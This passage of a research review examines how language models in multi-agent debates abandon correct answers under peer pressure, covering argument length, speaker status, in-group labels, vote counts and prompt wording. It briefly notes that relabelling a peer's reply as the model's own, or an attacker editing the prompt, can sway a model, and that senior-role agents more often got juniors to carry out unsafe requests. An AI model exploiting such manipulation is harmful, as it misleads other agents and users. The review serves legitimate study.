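We can learn little about ordinary debate from GPT-4o's high rates, because Hao and colleagues chose questions on which GPT-4o appeared to have gone from right to wrong after reading its peers' reasoning. They also tested GPT-4o on 14,055 cases that they had not selected this way, in which three peers named a wrong answer and one named the right one. GPT-4o abandoned only 5.1% of its right answers. It is also unfair to compare the three models' overall rates, because the questions were not chosen for DeepSeek's or Qwen's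 weaknesses.

The "earlier answer" in the prompt was also often made up, and matched GPT-4o's real first answer in only 253 of the 500 cases. In 193 of the others, the peer proposed the same wrong answer GPT-4o had originally given, so adopting it meant returning to its own first choice. But this doesn't explain most of the adoption. In the second 500-case version, GPT-4o chose the wrong answer 63.6% of the time when a peer proposed it and only 8.2% of the time when no peer did.

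Length is harder to rule out. The generic text was about 130 tokens longer than the assertion, and the specific argument was about 100 tokens longer than the generic text. Length alone probably doesn't explain DeepSeek's results, because the longer generic text made it less likely to adopt the wrong answer. For GPT-4o, the added length may have made both the generic text and the specific argument more persuasive.

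### Sharing a reasoning model's thinking

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, studied a longer kind of message, one that includes a reasoning model's intermediate steps, often called its thinking. A system can pass these steps on to other agents or hide them. The researchers paired seven models with one another to argue over MMLU questions. In each pair, they told one model to assume that a particular wrong option was true and argue for it. The other model, the reader, had already answered the question correctly and had to reply to the argument with a single letter. When the arguing model was a reasoning model, including its thinking in the message raised the share of readers that adopted the wrong answer by an average of 21.07 percentage points.

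Longer thinking text contains more reasoning but also more words. To separate the effects of the two, Zhao and colleagues tested one pair of small models, in which Hunyuan-7B wrote the argument and Qwen2.5-7B read it. They replaced the thinking with padding, random tokens or a repeated conclusion, each as long as the original thinking, and kept the rest of the message the same.

| Material in place of the thinking | Reader adopted the wrong answer |
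|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| Hunyuan's own thinking | 65.8% |
| Padding tokens | 62.3% |
| Random tokens | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
| Thinking by Gemini-2.5-flash on the same question | 32.4% |

Meaningless padding increased adoption by most of the amount that real thinking did, and repeating the conclusion increased it by more than real thinking did. Adoption rose from 47.0% with 20 tokens of padding to 67.8% with 1,000. Repeating the conclusion gave 62.3% adoption with only 20 tokens. Stating the conclusion once, surrounded by padding, gave about 73%, and stating it ten times in the same space did no better.

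Zhao and colleagues attribute much of this to length bias, a tendency to find longer messages more convincing. But a peer's message would not normally contain hundreds of random tokens or padding symbols, which software uses to make texts equally long. Such input may disrupt the reader's processing of the question rather than persuade it. In addition, the right option was always A and the wrong one always D. When the researchers swapped the letters, the differences between models persisted but the adoption rates changed.

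Gemini's thinking is the exception to the pattern, since it added text but reduced adoption below the level with no thinking. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that flawed or contradictory reasoning does harm. Gemini's thinking may also have correctly identified the option as wrong, in which case the reader was responding sensibly to the content. Either way, the amount of text alone did not determine whether Qwen2.5-7B adopted the option.

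With more natural messages, length also seems to help a wrong answer. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, gave a reader the opinions of five peers, one of which was told to argue for a wrong answer. As that peer's argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs, the reader's accuracy fell on most tasks. On BBQ, a benchmark of questions about social stereotypes, Qwen2.5-7B lost 3 to 4 points. Qwen2.5-14B lost about 10 points on BBQ questions whose text contains the information needed to answer them, but hardly any on the ambiguous ones, where the right response is that the answer can't be determined from the text. A longer argument can also contain more reasons, so this experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of content.

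Ko and colleagues also varied the style of argument, with three of the five peers arguing for the wrong answer. The peers stressed their own credibility, set out a structured logical case or appealed to emotion. None of these styles lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy more than neutral arguments did, and some slightly improved it. Appeals to credibility and logic did lower Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro. All three styles lowered that model's accuracy on ambiguous BBQ questions, by up to 7 points, but none did on the other BBQ questions. So a style that works on one model or task may fail on another.

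### Whether models judge arguments well

These results do not show that models judge arguments well, since the wrong arguments in these experiments persuaded them. A good judge should accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones after reading the arguments than after seeing the answers alone.

In five-agent debates, Hao and colleagues showed GPT-4o its peers' answers both with and without their reasoning, which allows a rough test of the arguments' effect. Adding the reasoning raised the adjusted rate at which agents adopted an available right answer from 33.1% to 40.4%, and the rate for wrong answers from 24.4% to 32.1%. The increase was about the same for right and wrong answers.

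Showing the reasoning did not help when only one agent had the right answer either. In 98 cases an agent was right and all four of its peers were wrong. These agents adopted a wrong answer 68.4% of the time when they saw only their peers' answers, and 95.9% when they could also read the arguments. In 270 other cases an agent was wrong, three peers shared its answer and one peer was right. The agent accepted the right answer 18.9% of the time when it saw only the answers, and 14.8% when it also saw everyone's reasoning. If GPT-4o had weighed the arguments mainly on their merits, a lone right peer should have persuaded the agent more often when its reasoning was visible.

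In fairness, copies of GPT-4o disagreed on these questions, and a copy had already produced the wrong arguments. A reader that cannot solve a problem may reasonably follow a plausible argument that turns out to be wrong. A better test would match sound and flawed arguments for length and style, and check whether readers accept the sound ones more often.

Some results do suggest that the quality of an argument affects how models respond. DeepSeek discounted the generic text, and all three models in the four-message experiment responded more to an argument about the question than to empty praise of an answer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models in the role of legal judges, reports "suggestive evidence" that the substance of a legal argument matters as well as its rhetoric. However, the effect was statistically significant in fewer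 than a third of the judge set-ups, and the paper draws no general conclusion from it.

On questions of opinion, an argument can also change a model's reasons without changing its answer. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* tested newer models on 50 survey questions. Two of them, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, rated their agreement with a position they had written earlier, from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree), once after a peer's argument and once after neutral filler of roughly the same length. When the peer disagreed and the model continued to disagree with it, Qwen's average rating was 6.74 after the filler and 5.81 after the argument. Inkling's barely changed, from 6.97 to 6.84. When the peer strongly agreed, both models gave almost the same ratings after the argument as after the filler, so length does not explain the drop in Qwen's rating. But the filler took no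 position, so the rating may have dropped because the peer disagreed rather than because of its argument.

The models in these debates changed their chosen option in only about 5% of turns. The rate rose only from 6.4% to 7.7% when a peer had private instructions to oppose the other model's central conclusion. In one exchange, Inkling and GPT-5.6 Terra both rejected the claim that university matters more for boys than for girls. Terra still challenged two of Inkling's reasons, that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right. Inkling accepted both objections and rewrote its position to concede the point about rights, but did not change its answer to the survey question.

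## Whether it matters who is said to be speaking, and how many agree

A peer's message usually comes with a name or a role, and often other messages agree with it. Researchers test whether these details matter by keeping the answer fixed and varying the speaker or the number of speakers, and one experiment removed the speaker.

### An answer without a speaker

Hu and Qu designed their no-source condition to test how much apparent conformity depends on having a peer. They tested six open-weight models with 1.5 billion to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and three sizes of Qwen2.5. The 2,500 questions came from seven datasets: ARC-Challenge (school science), MMLU-Pro, TruthfulQA and four sets of reasoning problems from BIG-Bench Hard.

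After each model answered a question, Hu and Qu added its answer to the context, followed by six lines that all asserted the wrong answer the model had rated most likely. They then asked the question again. In the no-source condition, every line read "The answer is X". In other conditions the lines came from numbered persons, from named people speaking informally, or from a panel of expert professors. Two baselines asserted no answer. One asked the model to double-check, and the other gave six neutral reminders such as "Please review the question carefully."

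The models wrote no reasoning. Hu and Qu took the most probable option letter as the answer each time, so random sampling could not cause a flip. They also ran the experiment with six lines asserting the right answer.

| What the model saw before answering again | Right answers lost when the lines were wrong | Wrong answers corrected when the lines were right |
|---|---|---|
| Request to double-check (no answer asserted) | 10.3% | 7.6% |
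| Neutral reminders (no answer asserted) | 19.7% | 9.6% |
| No source | 66.5% | 63.1% |
| Numbered persons | 57.4% | 55.5% |
| Named people, informal | 66.8% | 63.4% |
| Panel of expert professors | 79.4% | 78.4% |

Unattributed lines overturned more right answers than lines attributed to numbered persons, and only lines attributed to the expert panel clearly overturned more than the unattributed ones. Most of the panel's advantage came from the sentence introducing it. On questions where the models had been less than 90% confident, putting "Expert" before each line added 1.9 percentage points, and the introductory sentence added another 8.8.

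The averages combine models that responded differently. Numbered persons overturned more answers than unattributed lines in Llama (77.8% against 68.6%) and Gemma (48.5% against 42.0%), but fewer in the other four. The gap was widest in Qwen2.5-7B, which lost 91.8% of its right answers when the lines had no speaker and 60.9% when they came from numbered persons.

When the lines named an option that did not exist, such as E on a question with options A to D, the models lost only 15.2% of their right answers, so the repetitive format has little effect unless it names a real option. Six differently worded assertions overturned 65.9% of right answers, almost the same as six identical ones. Assertions naming a random wrong option overturned 60.7%, so the result does not depend on choosing the wrong option the model was most likely to pick.

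The effect also appeared when Hu and Qu hid the options and two of the models answered in their own words. These models lost 75.4% of their right answers after the assertion, but they also lost about 49% when only asked again, so the assertion accounts for a much smaller share of the loss than it does on multiple-choice questions.

### Whether an unattributed assertion is evidence

One could reply that a statement in a prompt is still evidence when no speaker is named, because text in a prompt is often true and somebody presumably had a reason to put it there. A student who found "The answer is B" printed on an exam paper might well take it for part of the answer key.

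Hu and Qu accept much of this. They use "speaker-free" to mean only that the prompt names no source, and they suggest that models treat a repeated answer as evidence and give it more or less weight depending on its apparent source. They tested this by adding a short source phrase to the six lines and giving them to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The lines overturned 98.9% of right answers when attributed to a retrieved reference, 98.7% when attributed to an expert and 97.0% with no source. The figure was 91.5% for a person, 85.3% for a database and 52.0% for an "unrelated random string".

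The lower figure for the random string supports the idea that models weigh the text as evidence. But an unrelated random string is not evidence, and it still overturned half of the right answers. The same two models lost only 7.5% on the same datasets when asked to double-check. Weak evidence should also have little effect on an answer that a model is nearly sure of, yet unattributed lines overturned 52% to 70% of the right answers to which the models had given a probability above 0.99.

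When all six unattributed lines were correct, models that had already given the right answer still abandoned it 25.7% of the time. Evidence for an answer should not make a model drop it, so the repeated lines probably also disrupt small models in some cruder way than by persuading them. A model that must reply immediately with a single letter has little chance to recover.

The experiment shows that a model can abandon a right answer without any mention of a peer, but it is less clear that attributing a claim to a speaker has little effect. Hu and Qu subtract 66.5% from 79.4% and treat the remaining 12.9 points as the contribution of the expert panel. This assumes that attributing an assertion to experts only adds to its influence. But attribution also turns a statement of fact into somebody's opinion, which may weaken it, as seems to happen with numbered persons. A benchmark needs a no-source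 condition to distinguish influence by peers from influence by repeated text, and even then it can't divide a result neatly between the two.

### Track record and status

The description of a speaker can change how far a reader moves toward the speaker's answer. Batra and colleagues gave each reader its own earlier argument for one answer and a peer's argument for another. A short note described the peer as either a tenured professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record "on questions like this". The table shows how changing the note affected the adoption margin.

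| Change in the peer's description | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person: poor record to strong record | +0.560 | +0.876 | +1.905 |
| Unknown record: ordinary person to professor | +0.077 | +0.011 | +0.793 |
| No description to professor with a poor record | −0.203 | −0.985 | −0.966 |

Changing the peer's record from poor to strong multiplied the odds that the model gave the peer's answer by about 1.8 in Qwen, 2.4 in Llama and 6.7 in Gemma. Describing the peer as a professor rather than an ordinary person had almost no effect on Qwen or Llama, but roughly doubled the odds in Gemma. Among peers with poor records, professors had no more influence than ordinary people on Qwen, and less on Llama and Gemma.

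The comparison somewhat favours track record, because a poor record is a reason to distrust the peer and being an ordinary member of the public is not. When Batra and colleagues rescaled the two effects inside the network so that the underlying changes were the same size, track record still had more influence, by a factor of 3.7 in Qwen, 14.3 in Llama and 1.4 in Gemma. The size of those changes therefore doesn't explain the difference, but the labels are still not equally strong. Comparing a strong record with an unknown one would be fairer.

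Giving weight to a peer's past accuracy is sensible if the stated record is true, but a model reading that record cannot check it. Models also respond to credentials that are less relevant to the question. Soffer and colleagues had seven peers unanimously give a wrong answer to questions on science, logic and similar subjects, and labelled the peers as "safety-aligned" or not. Conformity rose from 13.3% to 19.6% when the peers were labelled safety-aligned and fell to 6.2% when they were labelled as not safety-aligned.

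Status can also come from a role in an organisation. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) paired agents in 14 unequal relationships, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef. One agent tried to persuade the other over 10 to 15 turns, and GPT-5 judged from the conversation whether the attempt had succeeded. In all six models tested, the senior agent persuaded more often. The success rate was 25.0% for juniors and 30.9% for seniors in Qwen2.5-7B, and 15.7% for juniors and 18.2% for seniors in GPT-5. Senior agents were also slightly more successful at getting the other agent to carry out unsafe requests.

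These differences are small, and deference by the junior agent may not fully explain them. The agents wrote their own messages after the opening lines, so an agent playing a principal may have argued more forcefully than one playing a teacher. Batra and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the peer's argument the same. The judge agreed with human annotators in 83% of cases, so its errors could be larger than some of the differences.

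### Records learned from experience

In a real group, an agent may have to work out from past exchanges which peers are reliable. Many models can do this when the evidence is clear. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), models had to identify the most reliable of four peers from a history of interactions, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Most models were right more than 90% of the time on MMLU-Pro. On the harder GPQA questions, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash scored above 85%, while two small Qwen3 models scored between 40% and 52.5%.

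In Weng and colleagues' Trust protocol, wrong peers did more damage if they had been right in earlier rounds.

*Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult* (Chu, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) tested whether remembering useful peers improves a group's answers. Six copies of a model each received one passage per question. The same two agents always held the useful passages, and the other four held distractors. Each agent first answered alone, then three times read one peer's answer and revised its own. An algorithm outside the language model chose which peer to read and learned from readers' scores after each choice, which required access to the correct answers.

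The agents answered 40 questions, then 40 more with either the algorithm's record from the first set or a blank one. The saved record made them more likely to consult another agent that had a useful passage, by 4.9 percentage points for Qwen3-32B and 4.1 for Gemma-4-31B. Their final answers did not clearly improve. On a 100-point scale of overlap with the correct answer, Qwen's score fell by 1.3 points and Gemma's rose by 0.2, both within the margin of error.

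One likely reason is that the readers never saw the record. The record could change whose answer they read, but it gave them no reason to trust that answer more. When a Qwen agent and the chosen peer disagreed, the agent ended up with the peer's answer 27.4% of the time with a blank record and 25.6% with the saved one. The peer also sent only its answer, without the supporting passage.

Chu and colleagues also let the models choose which peers to consult on the first 40 questions, after showing them how useful each peer had been. Both models kept returning to the same one or two peers. Qwen's final score was 25.2, compared with 27.3 when it picked peers at random, and Gemma's was 13.1, compared with 12.7. A model that can identify a reliable peer when asked may still use peers' records poorly when choosing whom to consult.

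### The reader's own words and its own group

Language models give extra weight to text that the prompt presents as their own. Batra and colleagues took debates in which a peer disagreed with the model and swapped the two responses without changing their wording, so that the peer's response appeared under the label for the model's latest opinion. This raised the log-odds of the model preferring the peer's answer by 0.749 in Qwen, 1.086 in Llama and 1.302 in Gemma, which multiplies the odds by between 2.1 and 3.7. Moving a response to another place in the prompt without relabelling it had almost no effect.

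This suggests that a model tends to keep its earlier answer partly because the answer is labelled as its own. If only the quality of the argument or the model's recognition of its own style mattered, relabelling would have no effect. It also means that software that assembles the prompt incorrectly, or an attacker who can edit it, could make a peer's answer more persuasive by changing only its label.

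Soffer and colleagues examined a broader kind of ownership by assigning models to groups. They tested 12 models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters and asked each one only questions it had answered correctly alone. The seven peers all gave the same wrong option letter, without reasons. The prompt told the model its own group and labelled each peer as a member of that group or another. The rates below compare with 13.3% without groups.

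| Groups in the prompt | Wrong peers from the model's own group | Wrong peers from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Group Blue and Group Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |

Conformity averaged 16.7% with the model's own group and 7.6% with the other group across the three kinds of group. The direction matches a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues, in which people's conformity rose from 32% to 58% with their own group and fell to 8% with another group. The increase was much smaller in the models, and for model families it was not statistically significant.

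The colours are the most revealing case because they carry no information about who is likely to be right. The models conformed about four times as often to participants of their own colour as to others, and swapping the colours gave nearly the same results. Humans were the only outsiders whom the models did not significantly discount. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training may reward deference to people, or that models already treat unlabelled participants as human.

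The researchers then replaced one of the seven peers with an ally that gave the right answer. In Asch's early experiments, an ally cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. An ally from the same group as the wrong majority made little difference to the models' conformity. When the majority came from the model's own group and the ally from the other group, conformity rose from 16.7% to 21.4%, perhaps because the contrast drew attention to the groups. When the majority came from the other group and the ally from the model's own, conformity fell from 7.6% to 5.2%.

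Most of these effects shrank when the models reasoned before answering. Conformity was then 8.1% with the model's own group, 5.6% with the other group and 6.7% with no groups. Neither group's rate differed significantly from the rate with no groups. The majority was always wrong in these tests, so they can't show whether models also accept more corrections from their own group.

### Votes that others can see

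A speaker might also matter because the reader will have to deal with it later. Bito and colleagues tested this by adding social consequences to their vote between a banana and an apple. Each condition changed a sentence or two of the prompt, and they collected 120 votes for each combination of condition and number of peers. Five of the six models followed the peers more often when the prompt said that the vote would count in a performance review. Four did so when it described the peers as regular team members the model would keep working with. Llama-3.1-70B could not follow the peers more often because it already did so in every named ballot.

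For comparison, another prompt tested informational influence by saying that the peers had seen the room and recorded its wall colour and lighting. Five models then followed the peers more often. Only Llama-3.1-8B responded to none of these changes. Most of the models therefore respond both to what peers know and to the possible consequences of disagreeing with them.

Two further tests concerned a speaker's standing. In one, the prompt included a record of past meetings in which others had repeatedly backed the speaker's proposals, which made four models more likely to follow that speaker. The record might have worked as social pressure, but it might also have suggested that the speaker had good judgement. In the other test, a different speaker wore the same colour of shirt as the popular one. The matching shirt made three models follow the new speaker more often and one less often, while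 two never followed that speaker. The shirt results weakly support the idea that a speaker can gain influence by sharing an irrelevant attribute with a popular one.

Bito and colleagues also compared the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B under the two kinds of influence. Naming the ballot and giving the peers extra knowledge shifted the activity in different directions in the network's earlier layers. The researchers suggest the model may represent normative and informational conformity differently. But any two sentences with different meanings would probably produce different activity, so a stronger test would use many wordings for each kind of influence. The 120 votes in each set are also repetitions of nearly identical prompts, mostly with little or no randomness, so they are weak evidence of how the models would vote on other subjects.

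### How many agree

If models treated each speaker as a separate piece of evidence, several speakers should be more persuasive than a single speaker who repeats the same message. Hu and Qu compared the two cases using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the share of correct answers that the models lost.

| Source of the lines | 1 line | 2 lines | 3 lines | 6 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
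| Same unattributed line repeated | 91.6% | 83.0% | 81.4% | 74.7% |
| Different named speakers | 51.3% | 67.2% | 68.6% | 62.7% |

A second speaker made a clear difference, but a third added little, and six had less effect than two. Repeating the unattributed line made it less effective, perhaps because many identical lines look like an error. Hu and Qu conclude that repeated text can rival a real majority. The comparison is not quite fair, because the two rows already differ by 40 points when each has only one line. Having one named speaker repeat the answer six times would isolate the effect of repetition.

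The number of peers who are right has a much larger effect in an experiment by Hao and colleagues. They gave GPT-4o four peers on MMLU-Pro questions and used the answer key to control how many of them were right, with 250 cases in each condition. GPT-4o's accuracy was 5.6% when no peer was right, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

The first right peer, still facing three wrong ones, raised GPT-4o's accuracy by only 8.4 percentage points, to 14.0%. The second raised it by 47.2 points, to 61.2%, and the third by 28.0. The largest gain came when the wrong majority disappeared, but percentage points exaggerate changes near the middle of the scale. The second right peer multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 10, and the third multiplied them by about 5. If GPT-4o simply gave every peer equal weight, the two multipliers would be the same. The results are therefore less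 like a threshold, and closer to a steady count of votes, than the percentages suggest, although averages over many questions cannot show how the model decides on any one of them.

It is reasonable for a model that does not know the answer to follow the larger number of its peers, provided that they make their mistakes independently. But when models do this, debate corrects errors most readily in groups that are already mostly right. In Hao and colleagues' ordinary debates, only 11% of the agents that kept a wrong answer in the reflection control faced a majority of peers with the right answer.

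## Whether the effect survives a change of wording

Language models can respond differently to two prompts that a person would take to mean the same thing, so a measured effect of peers could depend on the researcher's wording. Hu and Qu checked for this by replacing six identical assertions with six differently worded ones, which overturned almost the same share of right answers. Other experiments reworded the peer's message, the instruction to the model reading it or the description of the situation, or moved the message elsewhere in the conversation. Some of these changes made little difference, while others had as large an effect as the peers did.

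### The peer's message

In the experiment that measured realized weights in eight small open models, Dhayalkar also varied how the other participant expressed an estimate while keeping the number the same. In the neutral version, the participant said only, for example, "My estimate is 80%". In the confident version, the participant "seemed highly confident" and said "I'm certain about this one." In the hesitant version, the participant "seemed quite unsure" and was "just guessing". A fourth version was also neutral but added a remark that the participant was taking part in the same task that day. At 21 words, it was the longest version, so it should have had the largest effect if only length mattered.

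The wording changed the average realized weight in most of the models. Dhayalkar plots these averages but doesn't list their values. The paper does give figures for simulated groups of 10,000 agents that follow each model's measured responses for 30 rounds. Every message within a group had the same wording. The table shows the groups' average final belief in four claims (one true, two false and one uncertain). The last column gives the average difference between the highest and lowest results among runs that differed only in wording.

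| Model | Neutral | Confident | Hesitant | Long | Average range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 94.6% | 77.7% | 95.8% | 95.3% | 18.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 90.4% | 94.6% | 87.3% | 84.1% | 11.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44.5% | 29.9% | 60.7% | 49.5% | 43.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.3% | 48.1% | 48.8% | 73.2% | 35.8 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 81.1% | 48.4% | 53.2% | 70.9% | 34.6 points |
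| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.3% | 35.0% | 49.4% | 54.2% | 19.6 points |
| Mistral-7B | 60.3% | 41.7% | 46.2% | 52.2% | 30.8 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62.6% | 48.0% | 38.9% | 65.5% | 27.8 points |

Length does not explain most of these differences. Compared with the neutral wording, the long wording moved the final belief by about 5 percentage points on average across the eight models, while the confident wording moved it by 19 and the hesitant wording by 15. The exception is Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the long wording had the largest effect.

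In five of the eight models, both the confident and the hesitant wording left the group with less belief in the claims than the neutral wording did, although one might expect confidence to make a message more influential and hesitation to make it less so. The final belief also includes any small upward or downward drift that builds up over the 30 rounds, so it measures influence only indirectly. The confident wording is also ambiguous. Someone who says "I'm certain about this one. It is 20%" may be sure that the claim is unlikely, or sure that 20% is the right estimate. The confident and hesitant versions changed both the description of the speaker and the speaker's own words, so the experiment can't show which change mattered.

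The last column also shows whether the wordings had consistent effects. If one wording always produced the highest belief and another always the lowest, the average range would equal the gap between the highest and lowest figures in the row. The two are nearly equal for Llama-3.1-8B, at 19.6 and 19.3 points. For Qwen2.5-3B, the average range is 43.1 points but the gap is 30.8, so the wording that raised belief the most must have differed between claims or starting conditions.

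Wording can matter even more when the message contains only an answer. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested eight models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B, on questions from five multiple-choice datasets. After a model had answered with its reasoning, the next user message gave a different answer, taken from another model. The models adopted that answer 24.1% of the time on average when the message formally asked them to "assess the following reasoning", although it contained only an answer letter. The average was 53.8% for "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" and 84.5% for "The answer should be C." DeepSeek-V3's rate rose from 8.1% with the formal wording to 83.4% with the last one.

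Kim and Khashabi attribute the high rates to a casual and assertive style. Assertiveness seems to explain the difference between the two casual messages better than casualness does, because "The answer should be C" is no more casual than "Are you sure?" The model may also have read the first message as an instruction from the user to give that answer. The formal version is harder to compare because it also told the model to take its "prior analysis into account", which may have helped the model keep its answer.

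These rebuttals came from a user, and the same wording may have a different effect when it comes from a peer. When Hao and colleagues had a peer add that its answer was correct, GPT-4o adopted the answer only 0.4 percentage points more often.

### The instruction to the reader

Hao and colleagues tested how much the instruction matters when no peer is involved. GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers on GPQA-Diamond when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. Both conditions used the same 594 earlier answers, without the reasoning behind them, and differed only in the instruction.

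The word "reconsider" may suggest that the earlier answer was wrong, even though the prompt contains no evidence against it. The size of the difference is uncertain (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 11.6 percentage points), but it is similar to the effect of peers. On the 105 questions from the same dataset on which five copies of GPT-4o disagreed, showing the model four peers' answers raised the share of changed answers from 39.2% to 46.5%, an increase of 7.2 points. If the instructions differ between the conditions with and without peers, the wording alone could therefore produce an apparent peer effect of about this size.

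The same test shows that an earlier answer in the prompt makes GPT-4o more consistent. The 8.8% is well below the 22.4% rate at which its answers disagreed when it answered from scratch each time. A control that repeats the question without the earlier answer would therefore overestimate how often an agent changes its answer in a debate, where the earlier answer stays in the context.

Dhayalkar's experiment has a mismatch of this kind. The control message began "Please reconsider your estimate", while the messages with a peer's estimate contained no such request. If those models respond to the word as GPT-4o did, the control overstates how far they would have drifted without a peer. This could affect Dhayalkar's correction to the count of updates that land outside the range of the two estimates, because the correction relies on the direction of that drift.

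Hao and colleagues also reworded their whole debate prompt while keeping its meaning. On the GPQA-Diamond disagreement questions, the share of answers that changed fell from 39.2% to 34.6% without peers, and from 46.5% to 41.4% after seeing peers' answers. The difference between the two conditions barely changed, from 7.2 to 6.8 points. This is a good reason to reword the no-peer control and the peer condition together.

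The strict-conformity rate fell from 29.2% to 25.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the original rate ran from 24.2% to 34.4%, so the fall could easily be due to chance. Showing the peers' answers in a different order lowered the rate less, to 27.2%.

### The description of the situation

A prompt can introduce the same list of opinions as a survey, a discussion or the views of fellow assistants. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested whether this wording matters. In their main experiment, each agent saw which of two opinions every other agent supported, but not its own earlier opinion, and then stated which one it supported. The pairs included political positions, such as gun control and gun rights, and everyday preferences, such as cats and dogs.

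The researchers described the agents' choices with a formula. If m is the number of agents supporting opinion A minus the number supporting B, divided by the size of the group, the probability that an agent chooses A is:

P(A) = ½ × [1 + tanh(β × (m + h))]

The function tanh rises in an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h measures its bias towards A. Suppose that 10 of 50 agents support A and 40 support B, so m is −0.6, and that each agent has a slight bias towards A, with h at 0.2. If β is 2, an agent chooses A 17% of the time. If β is 3, it chooses A 8% of the time, so it goes against the majority about half as often.

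De Marzo and colleagues compared five introductions to the list:

- The original read "Below you can see the list of all the other AI assistants", followed by an instruction to state an opinion.
- The peer version began "Your fellow AI assistants have shared their views on this topic".
- The survey version began "A group of AI agents has been surveyed".
- The discussion version began "You are joining a group discussion."
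- The minimal version read "Other AI assistants have stated their positions. Choose your position."

De Marzo and colleagues tried each version of the introduction on Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-5 mini, with three pairs of opinions, on gender, energy and climate change. The S-shaped curve fitted all the results, so agents in every case became more likely to choose an opinion as more of the others supported it. However, the fitted values of β and h depended on the introduction. They say these differences could determine whether a simulated group stays with a majority opinion that goes against the model's bias.

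This is good evidence that majority-following does not depend on a particular introduction. But all five versions used the same list, with one agent and one opinion per line, and ended with the same instruction to reply only with an opinion in square brackets. The models may have responded mainly to that list. A harder test would describe the group's views in a paragraph, or give only the totals. The models also answered with little or no reasoning, so the result may not hold for models that reason at length.

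Bito and colleagues, by contrast, found larger changes in some models when they added a sentence or two about whether a vote was anonymous or would affect a later evaluation. Those sentences changed the consequences of disagreeing, whereas a survey and a discussion are just two settings where an agent might hear the same opinions. A description can therefore change a model's behaviour by changing the situation, and researchers should not count that as sensitivity to wording.

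### The message's place in the conversation

In a debate, a model usually sees a peer's response after giving its own answer. Kim and Khashabi compared this arrangement with one that asks the model to choose between the two responses side by side, using the same pairs of responses in both. In the conversational version, the user's message after the model's answer contained another model's full reasoning and answer. In the side-by-side version, a single new prompt contained the question and both responses, labelled "First Response" and "Second Response".

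The original answer was right in about half the cases. When it was wrong, the researchers always chose a challenger whose answer was right. The table shows how often each model adopted the challenger's answer.

| Model | Originally right: in conversation | Originally right: side by side | Originally wrong: in conversation | Originally wrong: side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.5% | 22.3% | 45.6% | 41.1% |
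| GPT-4.1 | 23.5% | 13.4% | 49.0% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20.8% | 16.3% | 48.1% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66.5% | 56.1% | 80.3% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.8% | 35.7% | 46.6% | 54.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.3% | 43.4% | 91.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 49.6% | 25.7% | 80.6% | 55.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.7% | 35.5% | 89.1% | 71.3% |

Seven of the eight models adopted the challenger's answer more often in the conversation than when they compared the same two responses side by side, although the differences for DeepSeek-V3 were not statistically significant. GPT-4o mini did the opposite. The effect was largest in the Llama models. Llama-3.3-70B abandoned a right answer 80.3% of the time in the conversation and 43.4% of the time in the side-by-side comparison.

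On average, the models adopted the challenger's answer 45% of the time when they had been right and 66% of the time when they had been wrong. In the side-by-side comparison, the rates were about 31% and 56%. The conversation therefore made the models more willing to accept both wrong and right answers, but only slightly worse at telling them apart. Kim and Khashabi measure this ability by the gap between the two rates, which was 21.1 points in the conversation and 24.6 in the side-by-side comparison.

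The side-by-side prompt also asked the model to analyse both lines of reasoning before answering, while the conversational one told it to reply with just a letter. Soffer and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning cut conformity by about half in their experiment, so the request for analysis could explain much of the difference in results here. A fair comparison would ask for an analysis in both versions or in neither.

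Removing the conversation also removed the label showing that one response was the model's own. In Batra and colleagues' experiment, small models gave extra weight to text with such a label. If the label were the only influence, models should have kept their answers more often in the conversation than when the responses were shown side by side. Of the eight models, only GPT-4o mini did, so for the other seven the user's challenge or the request for an immediate answer must have outweighed the label.

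The results may carry over to debates between agents, because software often delivers a peer's response inside a user message. But a model may respond differently to a user's own challenge than to a message the user passes on from other agents. Testing this would require giving the model the same response in the same place and changing only its source.

### Whether direction is more stable than size

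*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of direction and size. Jhang asked models how probable a statement was before and after they read one new sentence, which human annotators had already labelled as making the statement more or less likely. In Jhang's example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a nearby water-splashing festival should make rain seem less likely. Each prompt introduced the new sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

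Jhang measured how far the probabilities moved in the expected direction:

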